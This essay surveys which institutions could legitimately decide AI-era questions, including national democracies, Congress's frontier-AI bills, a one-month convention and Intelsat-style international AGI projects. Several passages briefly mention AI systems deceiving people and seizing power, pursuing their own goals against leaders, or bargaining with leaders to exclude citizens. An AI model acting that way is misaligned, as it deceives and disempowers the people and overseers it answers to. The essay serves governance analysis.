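# Which institutions could legitimately decide the long-run goals of a civilization transformed by AI

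## What would have to be decided, and what makes a decision legitimate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Some researchers who expect these soon also expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of technical progress happen in a few years or less. A society that went through one would have to decide questions no earlier society has faced, such as who owns the resources of space and whether an AI system can hold property. Some of these decisions could stand for a very long time. Political philosophers have long asked who has the right to make choices on behalf of everyone else. The candidates for making these choices include elected governments, international bodies,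 assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, markets, and human deliberation with AI's help. Some writers think nobody should settle the largest questions yet.

Speed is part of the difficulty. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technical progress into less than ten years. To illustrate the political effects, they imagine the century since 1925 happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. An intelligence explosion would speed up events in a similar way, but people would not think ten times faster to keep up, and parliaments would not meet ten times as often.

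### Five decisions

Somebody has to decide whether resources beyond Earth go to whoever arrives first, to the highest bidder, or to everyone under some agreed division. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry beyond Earth could become much larger than industry on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, and that sending a one-kilogram probe towards each at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute.

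Digital minds are AI systems or other software that may have experiences and interests of their own. Nobody knows how to tell whether a given system has either. Legislators could still protect such minds against torture, let them earn wages, own property and sue, or restrict which minds anyone may create. Giving them votes would be harder, because one vote per running copy would give most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

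Someone also has to decide what values the strongest AI systems act on and whom they answer to. A developer might build a system to obey its operator, its government or a written constitution, and might give it more or less freedom to refuse orders. Once such systems run armies and civil services, these become choices about political power. Even dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, but perfectly loyal machines would remove that dependence.

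Another decision is how far and how fast AI itself should be allowed to advance. This question has already reached ordinary politics. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a call from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for international action against uncontrolled development of superintelligence, and that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026.

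The last decision concerns income. If human labour earns little, most income will go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistribute it. Ownership of both is already far more unequal than earnings. A society could accept this inequality, tax the owners and pay out the proceeds, or spread ownership more widely.

The five decisions affect one another. Property rights for digital minds would change who receives income. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that freedoms for AI systems could reduce safety by hastening a gradual loss of human control, or improve it by weakening the systems' motive to deceive people and seize power.

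### Why some of them might be permanent

A parliament can repeal a tax it regrets, but a decision about long-run goals could lead to lock-in, where something such as a set of values or a distribution of power becomes practically impossible to change. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on the long-run future, finds this everyday definition slightly inaccurate, because the rulers of a locked-in society might be able to change it but never want to. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. Lock-in therefore comes in degrees, since "notably" and "much" have no precise thresholds.

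Little in history has lasted, which looks like evidence against the idea that anyone could decide a civilization's long-run goals. MacAskill replies that past changes had particular causes, which advanced technology might remove. Rulers died, could not fix the values of the next generation, and left behind institutions that drifted. New inventions, natural disasters, revolts and foreign armies also caused change.

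The main example in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the essay in that series on lock-in, is a constitution that machines enforce. A dominant power, such as a country, a company or an alliance, trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, for instance by designing every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in disputed cases. It stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in several places. As the enforcing systems learn and change, it reloads the original copy to check that they still have their original goals. It is as if Americans could still ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant in the US Constitution. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's machines would obey.

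Long-run goals could also become fixed without a constitution. A leader who lived indefinitely, or whose mind ran as software, would never have to give up power. People who could design the next generation, digital or biological, could choose its preferences. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to conquer, because an attacker would have to cross light-years in view of the defender, and a cloud of dust would wreck anything arriving at close to the speed of light. If so, the first division of the stars might shape every later one.

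A regime could also become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that entrenches itself for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But a government with a 10% risk of falling in each term would almost certainly fall in the end, however long the terms became. To have a real chance of lasting for ever, it must also reduce that risk. If the risk were 10% in the first term and halved in each term after that, the government's chance of never falling would be about 81%. More generally, the risk per year has to decline faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the time elapsed.

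All of this rests on argument rather than observation. The scheme for an enforced constitution also assumes that developers can reliably give an AGI the goals they intend, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that there is no widely agreed method for doing so. The five decisions also differ in how final they would be. A later government could revise a tax on AI profits, as long as power stayed dispersed enough for a government with different views to take office. It could lift a limit on AI development within the year, but nobody might be able to recall a superintelligence already at work. The division of star systems looks hard to reopen. The decision about what the strongest AI systems obey may matter most, because those systems could enforce all the others.

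### Who decides by default

Unless someone arranges otherwise, these decisions fall to whoever has the most power at the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse name politicians and the chief executives of AI companies as examples of people with the most power over the development of superintelligence. In practice, that means a few leading firms and the governments that host them. The firms choose what their AI systems learn to value and whom those systems obey. Governments can license the firms' work, take it over or ban it.

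A small lead among these actors might grow without any aggression. Suppose that the size of an economy after time *t* is e raised to the power *t*ⁿ, and that the leader is one unit of time ahead on the same curve. With *n* = 1, ordinary exponential growth, the leader stays about 2.7 times as large as its rival. With *n* = 2, the ratio rises from about 20 at *t* = 1 to about 150 at *t* = 2. This is a toy model, and nobody knows whether real growth would take that shape. A leader could also extend its lead by filing patents on an enormous scale, building on the high seas or in space, where ownership is unclear, or writing the rules while others still needed its favour. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others even if no small group seizes control, and some writers think the first AGI project could turn into a world government.

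Some of the hard questions could be left to a well-behaved superintelligence. But an agreement to share power has to come early, while the parties are still unsure who will end up with power and each has a reason to insure against losing.

### Right, belief and the sources of legitimacy

Whether it would be wrong for the default deciders to go ahead depends on what gives anyone the right to decide. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, or to make decisions that others have reason to accept. It has perceived legitimacy if people believe it has this right, whether or not it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber studied only perceived legitimacy. He traced people's belief to tradition, faith in a particular leader and trust in legality, and he thought this belief held societies together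 more steadily than self-interest or habit.

In ordinary politics, people's belief in an institution is at least some evidence of its right to rule. But if someone had designed people's minds to approve of a regime, even their unanimous approval would not be such evidence. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would more probably endorse it than secretly hate it, because someone would have designed them to.

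Legitimacy also requires less than justice does. John Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust, and most people rely on something like this idea whenever they obey a law they voted against. If only perfectly just institutions deserved support, people who disagree about justice could never build institutions together.

Scholars of the European Union distinguish three sources of legitimacy (Schmidt and Wood 2019, *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*). Input legitimacy depends on who takes part and whether governments respond to them. Output legitimacy depends on results. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the process in between is inclusive, open to civil society and visible to outsiders, and whether officials answer for what they do. Scholars often assume that good results can make up for thin participation, or that participation can make up for bad results.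 A fair process can't make up for either problem, but a bad process can discredit even wide participation and good results.

Of these sources of legitimacy, results are the weakest for decisions about the far future, since nobody can judge a division of star systems by its effects before it is in place. Legitimacy has to depend more on participation and process. Greater knowledge does not make up for the lack of results. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that whoever knows best is therefore entitled to command. Joseph Raz gives expertise a limited role, holding that an authority is legitimate if people who follow it act better on the reasons they already have than they would by relying on their own judgement. But they need some way to check its record, and Rost doubts that they could do so if the authority were vastly more intelligent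 than they are.

### Who counts as affected

The all-affected principle is a popular answer to the question of who should participate in a decision. It holds that everyone whose interests the decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017) traces the principle to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all", in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*. Fung and Gray (2024) observe in *The All-Affected Principle* that much of its attraction lies in its simplicity.

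It is less clear how much of a say affected people should have. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, interprets it as a right to take part, through a vote or some other direct influence. On a looser reading, it would be enough for someone to consider their interests or plead on their behalf. The difference matters greatly for people not yet born, because they cannot vote but someone can advocate for them.

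The principle is also circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed to solve this by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of determining who should take part. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* quotes F. G. Whelan's more radical objection that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about its own boundaries at all.

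Some decisions about AI and space make this circularity worse because they determine who will exist. Suppose an assembly must choose between a law that permits a trillion digital minds and one that permits none. If it permits them, a trillion beings will live under a law they had no say in. If it forbids them, they will never exist, so no one will have been left out. Whether the assembly excluded anyone therefore depends on how it voted. Giving every *possible* mind a say wouldn't solve the problem, because the number of possible minds is unlimited, and whoever designed the actual ones could choose their opinions. The principle that everyone affected should have a say can't supply a complete list of voters, but it still counts against excluding people who are already alive, as the default deciders would.

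### A standard for global institutions

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) tried to explain how bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council could be legitimate without a world electorate. They argued that a legitimate institution gives people "content-independent" reasons to comply, meaning reasons that hold whatever one thinks of the particular rule.

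They reject the simpler tests. The consent of states is too weak, because many states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states does better, but a small democracy can hardly afford to stay out of the WTO, and democracies tend to overlook foreigners. Democracy on a world scale would need a global public that debates common affairs, and there is none. In place of these they propose what they call the Complex Standard:

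- Democratic states that respect rights give the institution their continuing consent.
- The institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, no feasible alternative would bring significantly greater benefits, and its conduct matches its own procedures and stated goals.
- It provides reliable information, outside groups can check and contest what it does, and it can revise its goals and the terms on which it answers for itself.

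The conditions on rights, benefits and conduct can be met to different degrees, and an institution that meets more of them more fully has a stronger claim to legitimacy. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq failed on conduct. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, while UN bodies neglected their own accountability procedures.

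The demand for revision would rule out locking in even an admirable constitution by having machines enforce it forever with no means of amendment. But Buchanan and Keohane offered their standard only "for the time being", and for institutions that generally lack coercive power of their own. A body that allocated star systems or controlled a superintelligence would have far more power than the WTO, so it seems reasonable to ask more of it. The standard's reliance on outside scrutiny is another weakness. Rost argues that if the authority is itself a superintelligence, checks that usually work independently would begin to fail together, because they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight.

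### Five questions on which the proposals part

Almost everyone who proposes an institution for these decisions wants it to be fair and wise. The proposals differ more usefully on the following:

1. Consent and durability. Would people accept the arrangement at the start, and would it last once they had?
2. Binding successors. Can those who decide now commit later governments? A promise that any successor may drop protects little, and one that no successor can ever drop is itself a form of lock-in.
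3. Local consent. When a decision burdens one place or group for centuries, is the agreement of the people nearest to it necessary, and is it enough?
4. Those without a vote. Who speaks for future people, digital minds and others who cannot take part, and who chose the speaker?
5. Power and speed. Would the companies and governments that already hold the levers obey the institution, and could it reach a decision before events had made the decision for it?

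## Elected national governments

Elected governments already have more of the necessary powers than any other candidate institution. They can license or ban a technology, tax the profits from it, and decide who may own property or sue. They command the police who enforce these rules, and most of their citizens accept the constitutions that establish them, so nobody would have to design a new institution and persuade people to obey it. *Liberalism Forever*, a 2026 paper by Goldstein and Salib, argues that markets and democracy together would remain the best way to run a civilization even after advanced AI and the settlement of space. In a Forethought interview about the paper, also titled *Liberalism Forever*, they call this their "null hypothesis", the view to hold until someone shows that existing institutions would fail.

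Goldstein and Salib ask which institutions are most likely to find good futures and back out of bad ones, rather than trying to describe the best future. They use Marx as an example to warn against pessimism. He saw real dangers in early industrial economies, such as pressure on wages and the concentration of capital, and concluded that capitalism was heading for a crisis. He did not foresee that democracies would build welfare states, or that wages would rise far above those of his day. Goldstein and Salib think many forecasts of disaster after AGI make a similar mistake by leaving out how societies would respond to the danger. But the workers who won those welfare states could strike, and governments needed them as soldiers and taxpayers. Advanced AI might take away that bargaining power.

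### Five arguments for democracy

One argument for democracy is that voting pools what people know. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two policies, a majority of three voters will be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98%. Goldstein and Salib concede that this argument weakens as technology improves individual predictions, because a crowd adds little to a forecast that is already nearly certain. AI could also weaken the argument if most voters consulted the same system, because they would tend to make the same mistakes, and 101 votes might carry little more information than one.

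Democracy also gives leaders a reason to provide public goods, which benefit everyone. Goldstein and Salib take this argument from selectorate theory, a model by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors. It assumes that leaders want to stay in power and must please just enough supporters to do so. Imagine a country of 100 people whose leader has a budget of 100. The leader can divide the money among supporters or spend it all on a sea wall worth 2 to every resident. A dictator who depends on ten supporters can give them 10 each, which is worth more to them than the wall. An elected leader who needs 51 votes can give each supporter only about 1.96, so those supporters would rather have the wall.

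The incentive is imperfect. If the wall were worth 1.5 to each person, the country would still gain 150 from spending 100, but 51 supporters would rather have the money. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why advanced AI would weaken the incentive. The model works as well for a budget of trillions as for a budget of 100, and it requires only that leaders still need votes to stay in office.

Another argument, from a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, is that elections can make promises credible. In a country without elections, a rich elite sets the taxes, and the poor can either accept them or revolt. A revolt may fail, and it destroys wealth whoever wins. When the danger of revolt is high, the elite would rather tax itself and pay the poor than face one. But the poor know that the elite will stop paying once the danger passes, so they reject the offer and revolt. Giving the poor the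 vote solves this problem because the voter in the middle of the income range then decides how much to tax, and the elite could take the vote away only with broad consent or by a coup. The poor can therefore expect the payments to continue after the threat of revolt has faded.

If machines made revolt impossible, an elite would no longer have the fear of revolt as a reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the threat will disappear, because new technology may give ordinary people powerful weapons, and AI systems with their own goals may come into conflict with leaders and demand a share of the wealth. Neither possibility offers citizens much reassurance, since a government afraid of homemade weapons might watch its citizens more closely instead of sharing more with them, and leaders and AI systems might strike a bargain that leaves everyone else out.

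For existing democracies, the model suggests a different worry, that an army of obedient machines would make a coup easier. Some of these democracies may already be weak. Lucky, reviewing Acemoglu's 2026 book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, writes that liberties and rights have declined around the world over the past two decades.

Elections also correct mistakes. Voters can remove a government when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best, and the losers accept the result because they may win next time. Goldstein and Salib think this argument becomes stronger after advanced AI, since governments will be less certain what works and a dictator who never aged could otherwise entrench a bad policy for centuries. That seems right for decisions a later government can reverse, but voters might discover too late that releasing a superintelligence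 had been a mistake. Elections may also come too rarely, because if technical progress were ten times as fast, a four-year term would contain forty years' worth of change.

Finally, democracy helps people with different values to live together. Votes give many groups some influence, legislators bargain over the details, and rights protect minorities. A population of enhanced humans, AI systems and software copies of human minds might disagree more than people do now, and have more destructive ways of fighting, so compromise would be more valuable. Goldstein and Salib also hope that public argument will improve people's values. A group that shut itself off from uncomfortable moral ideas would lose the benefits of dealing with outsiders. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that public argument will improve values only if open debate favours true ideas over merely catchy ones.

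### A state that no longer needs its citizens

These arguments hold only if a government that loses an election has to leave office. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments listen to their citizens largely because they need them to pay taxes, run offices, fight wars and obey most laws voluntarily. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. AI could gradually remove these reasons without a coup or a rebellion by machines.

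Labour has earned about 60% of US national output for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, governments would get most of their revenue from taxes on AI profits and would gain little financially by educating their citizens or keeping them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their people.

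A government with loyal machines would also no longer depend on soldiers, who can refuse orders, or need to treat their families tolerably well. AI surveillance might let it break up a protest before it began. Elections could still continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, and citizens would find it harder to follow or challenge the answers. A country that kept humans in these roles might fall behind its rivals, and companies that profited from AI could spend some of their growing wealth lobbying against any attempt to slow this shift.

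*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A long interruption would give voters more time to respond, but the scenario requires only that AI become good enough to replace most workers, officials and soldiers.

Goldstein and Salib reply that voters would use their power before they lost it. If AI took most jobs, most of the electorate would demand redistribution, not just a poor minority. Redistribution would keep ordinary people as the economy's main customers, so companies would continue to make what people wanted. Human work might also keep more of its value than Kulveit and colleagues expect, for instance because some customers prefer to deal with a person.

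They also think the comparison with rentier states is mistaken. That comparison draws on the economist Hazem Beblawi's account, in which a rentier state lives on income from abroad that only a few of its people help to collect. A Gulf monarchy owns its oil and sells it to foreigners, so it needs little from its citizens. A government that taxed privately owned AI would need the owners' cooperation, because they could withhold taxes or halt production, much as workers can strike today. If redistribution let many people buy a share of the AI, the government would depend on many people. Even if one company owned all of it, a majority could vote to seize the company or regulate it heavily. Norway also has large oil revenues, and its government still answers to voters.

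This reply is persuasive where many people own AI and elections still decide who governs. Goldstein and Salib accept that other patterns of ownership could produce very different politics. A government that owned the only AGI would look much like a Gulf monarchy, since it would need hardly any citizens to produce its income. If a handful of companies owned the best systems, the government would depend on those companies, and the public would have to rely on its votes to control both. The argument is also somewhat circular, because people need a share of the wealth to keep their political power and need that power to keep their share. A healthy democracy might maintain both for a long time, but a country that lost either would have no obvious way to recover it.

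Norway is weaker evidence than it seems. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still depends on Norwegians to staff the army, police and ministries. Depending on the owners of AI for taxes would not replace that dependence. If every soldier and police officer were a machine that obeyed the head of government, those owners would have no more power to withhold taxes than anyone else, and a defeated leader could stay in office. Goldstein and Salib have a good case that living on AI profits need not make a government ignore its people. But to keep elections meaningful, a country would also have to prevent any one person or office from controlling its automated forces.

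### Short horizons

A government that answers to its voters may still neglect the distant future if the voters do. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although each dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. Precautions against AI accidents have the same political drawback, because voters don't see the accidents they prevent.

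In a survey experiment reported in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that people valued a policy less when its benefits came later, largely because they doubted that it would work as promised or that later politicians would stick to it. There was little evidence that people simply wanted the benefits sooner. If doubt is the main cause, rather than impatience, better forecasts and firmer commitments could make voters more farsighted. But firmer commitments also make it harder for later voters to correct a mistake.

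Legislators sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades away. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Jacobs studied pension decisions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He concluded that governments could invest in the future if they felt electorally safe, expected large long-term gains, and had institutions that let them overcome opposition from the groups that would pay. Pensions are a fairly easy case, however, because many of the people who pay higher contributions will live to collect the benefits, whereas voters who set aside a star system for people born in a thousand years will get nothing back.

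Advanced AI could reduce elected governments' short-termism in two ways. In an intelligence explosion, policy effects that used to take decades might appear before the next election, when voters could still punish the government responsible. People might also live much longer, which could make voters care more about the distant future. Goldstein and Salib expect this of investors with lifespans of millennia, and the same should be true of voters. But people with ordinary lifespans would probably make the first decisions about AI and space.

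### One country's voters

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If American companies built the first superintelligence, Congress could decide what it obeyed on behalf of the other 96%, who cannot vote in American elections. Selectorate theory explains why a leader might ignore them. In the sea wall example, the elected leader would make the same choice even if the wall flooded the country next door.

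Goldstein and Salib imagine a future with many levels of government, in which planets largely rule themselves and share only the basic rules they need for peaceful relations. That would answer the objection, but it is an illustration rather than a plan, and its widest level would no longer be a national government. They also respond to the fear of lock-in, noting that the standard argument for it assumes one institution with unchallenged military and economic power. They reply that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights help to prevent one. But these safeguards limit what a government can do to its own citizens, and wouldn't stop a democracy from dominating every other country. MacAskill expects some country or alliance to become powerful enough to do that.

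Countries without major AI companies would also lose much of the protection that Goldstein and Salib describe, because their voters couldn't seize or tax a company based abroad. If their governments came to depend on payments from the countries that hosted AI, they would fit Beblawi's definition of a rentier state almost exactly.

One argument for national decisions is that someone has to act first, and an elected legislature is more accountable than a chief executive or a dictator. That is a good reason for Congress to regulate the companies within its reach, but it doesn't give Congress the right to divide up space for everyone, because Americans can authorize their legislature to act only for themselves.

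### Where the US Congress stands

Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI by September 2026. None of the main proposals for regulating the most advanced models had become law by early December. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" and pointed to its earlier failure to regulate social media.

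Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three leading proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much control they would give the government:

- The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
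- Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organizations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grew.

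The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, Democratic representative Don Beyer calls the outline a roadmap "for the country and the world", but only Americans elect the Congress that would vote on it.

Congress can move quickly by its own standards. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, seven weeks after publishing a discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Policy Gradients explained that this version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. By December, none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Sponsors had changed their minds on a central issue within five months, the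 kind of correction Goldstein and Salib expect from democracies.

Passing and applying a law takes longer. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. At ten times the usual pace of progress, 15 years' worth of change would happen in that time. All three proposals also deal mainly with the safety and pace of AI development, and leave the ownership of space and the rights of digital minds unsettled.

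The White House has moved faster. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, and the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach to approving models into law. Presidents are elected too, but Congress has not voted on a policy that rests on one president's orders, and the next president can drop it. Hashim and colleagues also report a poll in which voters wanted the next president, who will not be elected until November 2028, to support an AI slowdown.

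## International bodies and coalitions of states

Congress represents only Americans, so a decision on behalf of everyone seems to require an institution shared by many countries. Governments could set one up in advance, or one could emerge unintentionally if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it governed the world in practice. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar explain how that could happen and ask who should run such a project.

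### From an AGI project to a world government

If developers can reliably give an AGI the goals they intend, the first project to build one must decide what constitution the system follows, who rules on unclear cases and who may amend the text. The obvious choice for both roles is the project's governing board. The board would then control the AGI and, through it, any systems the AGI helped to build.

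If there is also a large intelligence explosion, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence and the project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world completely unless others stop it soon. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army of machines, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and claim the resources of space. It could still publish its models or hand them to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to.

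The argument fails if AI progress hits bottlenecks, if competitors catch up within weeks, or if the project cannot keep advancing without outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the evidence cannot rule out an intelligence explosion that is extremely fast, long and concentrated.

Of the actors that could run the project, a private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its government has far more force and can take it over. Other countries could restrain a single government's project by threatening war, or by withholding parts for chipmaking until they received a copy of the model. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition, because its members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. Their design accepts some loss of outside pressure in exchange for pressure among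 members, which is worthwhile only if the other members can restrain the strongest one.

### A one-month convention

MacAskill has also sketched a way for governments to act before any project gets that far ahead. Under his plan, which Forethought published, a panel of leading experts decides when the intelligence explosion has begun, guided by measures of AI ability, investment and economic growth. The United States promises beforehand to pause its most advanced AI development for one month after the panel decides this, and hosts a convention during that month. Any other country may send delegates if it verifiably pauses too and does not steal model weights or do anything similarly aggressive.

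The delegates would draft treaties on matters with little or no law. MacAskill's list includes limits on AI development, ownership of ocean deuterium (a fuel for fusion power) and of solar energy in space, new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital beings, and ways to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. He would rather cover these subjects in one convention than in separate ones, because they affect one another and rapid progress will raise unforeseen ones.

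The panel would have to choose carefully when to act. If it acted too early, politicians would not believe that anything unusual was near, and AI could give the delegates less help. If it waited too long, the leading country might no longer fear a cut in its chip supplies, or even nuclear retaliation.

MacAskill considers the objection that the United States might refuse to pause if it could gain everything by pressing on. He replies that a pause would reduce the danger of theft, supply cuts and pre-emptive attack, and that political leaders have reason to fear an upheaval that might remove them from power. AI researchers could add pressure by agreeing to stop work after the threshold unless the government kept its promise. The United States would also lose little from a month's pause if its lead were longer than a month. MacAskill expects it to be, but concedes that the plan might fail otherwise.

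A harder problem is that the United States might soon be strong enough to ignore any treaty it had signed. MacAskill answers that it may choose to comply, and that the treaties could include means of enforcement, such as moving all further AI development into an international project. There is little hope of voluntary compliance. Enforcement through a joint project is more promising, but the convention would then mainly serve to found that project, and the outcome would depend mostly on how the project works.

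He also has to explain why the convention would do better than the League of Nations or the UN, which he calls "pretty toothless". He points to narrower agreements that worked, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But each dealt with a single subject, which counts against his preference for bundling.

MacAskill thinks the best alternative to his proposal is to write substantive rules now, but he prefers to wait because later negotiators would know more and have better AI to help them. A reader who commented on the proposal warned that governments might neglect gradual harms while they prepared for an intelligence explosion that never came. MacAskill also expects the United States to make the final decisions, with other delegates providing only "input", because he doubts that it would accept a more equal arrangement.

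### Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its model for a joint project on Intelsat, the organization that ran the first global network of communications satellites. According to the paper, the United States led in this technology in the early 1960s and could have built the network alone, but it chose to work with partners, largely to win prestige and influence in its contest with the Soviet Union. Even if it had built the network alone, other countries would have had to build or permit ground stations.

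Congress created a company called COMSAT in 1962 to set up a communications satellite system with other nations. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Votes depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and another rule kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required 12.5% from other members. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so with their support the United States could overcome a European blockade. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

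The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for these favourable terms, and it did so even though it expected to lose its dominance. Talks began in 1969, the year the network reached every inhabited region, and new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself and gave members a procedure for setting up regional systems.

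A leading power can therefore keep a promise to share control. But by 1973 the United States already had the global network it wanted, and losing votes over satellites did not endanger its security. A country that controlled superintelligence would give up far more by sharing control, and its partners might have nothing left to bargain with.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model in detail, though it says many of the specifics are surely wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would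 agree not to train the most advanced models outside it.

The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had neither trained such models without permission nor attacked members. Half of that 10% would be divided equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares too, but only countries would vote.

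A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values the AI follows and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these, but it would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

That requirement matters because if companies bought the whole 23% and the votes attached to it disappeared, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly over two thirds. Only the founders' separate agreement would then restrain it. The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal omits the requirement.

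The proposal also includes physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its models and divide the pieces among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two thirds to agree. These measures should make a sudden seizure harder, though Americans could disconnect the kill switches in American data centres.

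The United States would get a monopoly that it largely controlled, a more secure supply of chips and help with the cost. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines if it refused to cooperate. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But in an intelligence explosion, five years after AGI could be too late, because the United States might no longer need the other members.

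The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would avoid a monopoly. In the scenario recommended in its *AI 2040*, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The group wants to keep anyone from getting far enough ahead to rule, whereas Forethought wants one developer to have a large enough lead that it can slow down.

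### Votes when countries can create citizens

Digital minds make it hard to divide votes between countries. Suppose two countries start with equal populations, and one then doubles its population every year by creating digital citizens. Under one person, one vote, that country has two thirds of the votes after one year, enough to pass a major decision. After ten years it has 1,024 citizens for each one in the other country, and 99.9% of the votes.

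Fixed shares prevent this takeover, because each country keeps half the votes whatever happens to its population. But each citizen of the larger country has only 1/1,024 of the voting weight of a citizen of the smaller one. That is a severe inequality if the digital citizens have experiences and interests of their own, but it may not be unjust if their government created them only to win votes. An outsider might find it hard to tell which is the case.

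A compromise formula would not help much. If votes rose with the square root of population, the growing country would have 32 times as many votes as its neighbour after ten years, or 97% of the total. Members could limit how many new citizens counted each year, but countries with few digital citizens would want a limit of zero.

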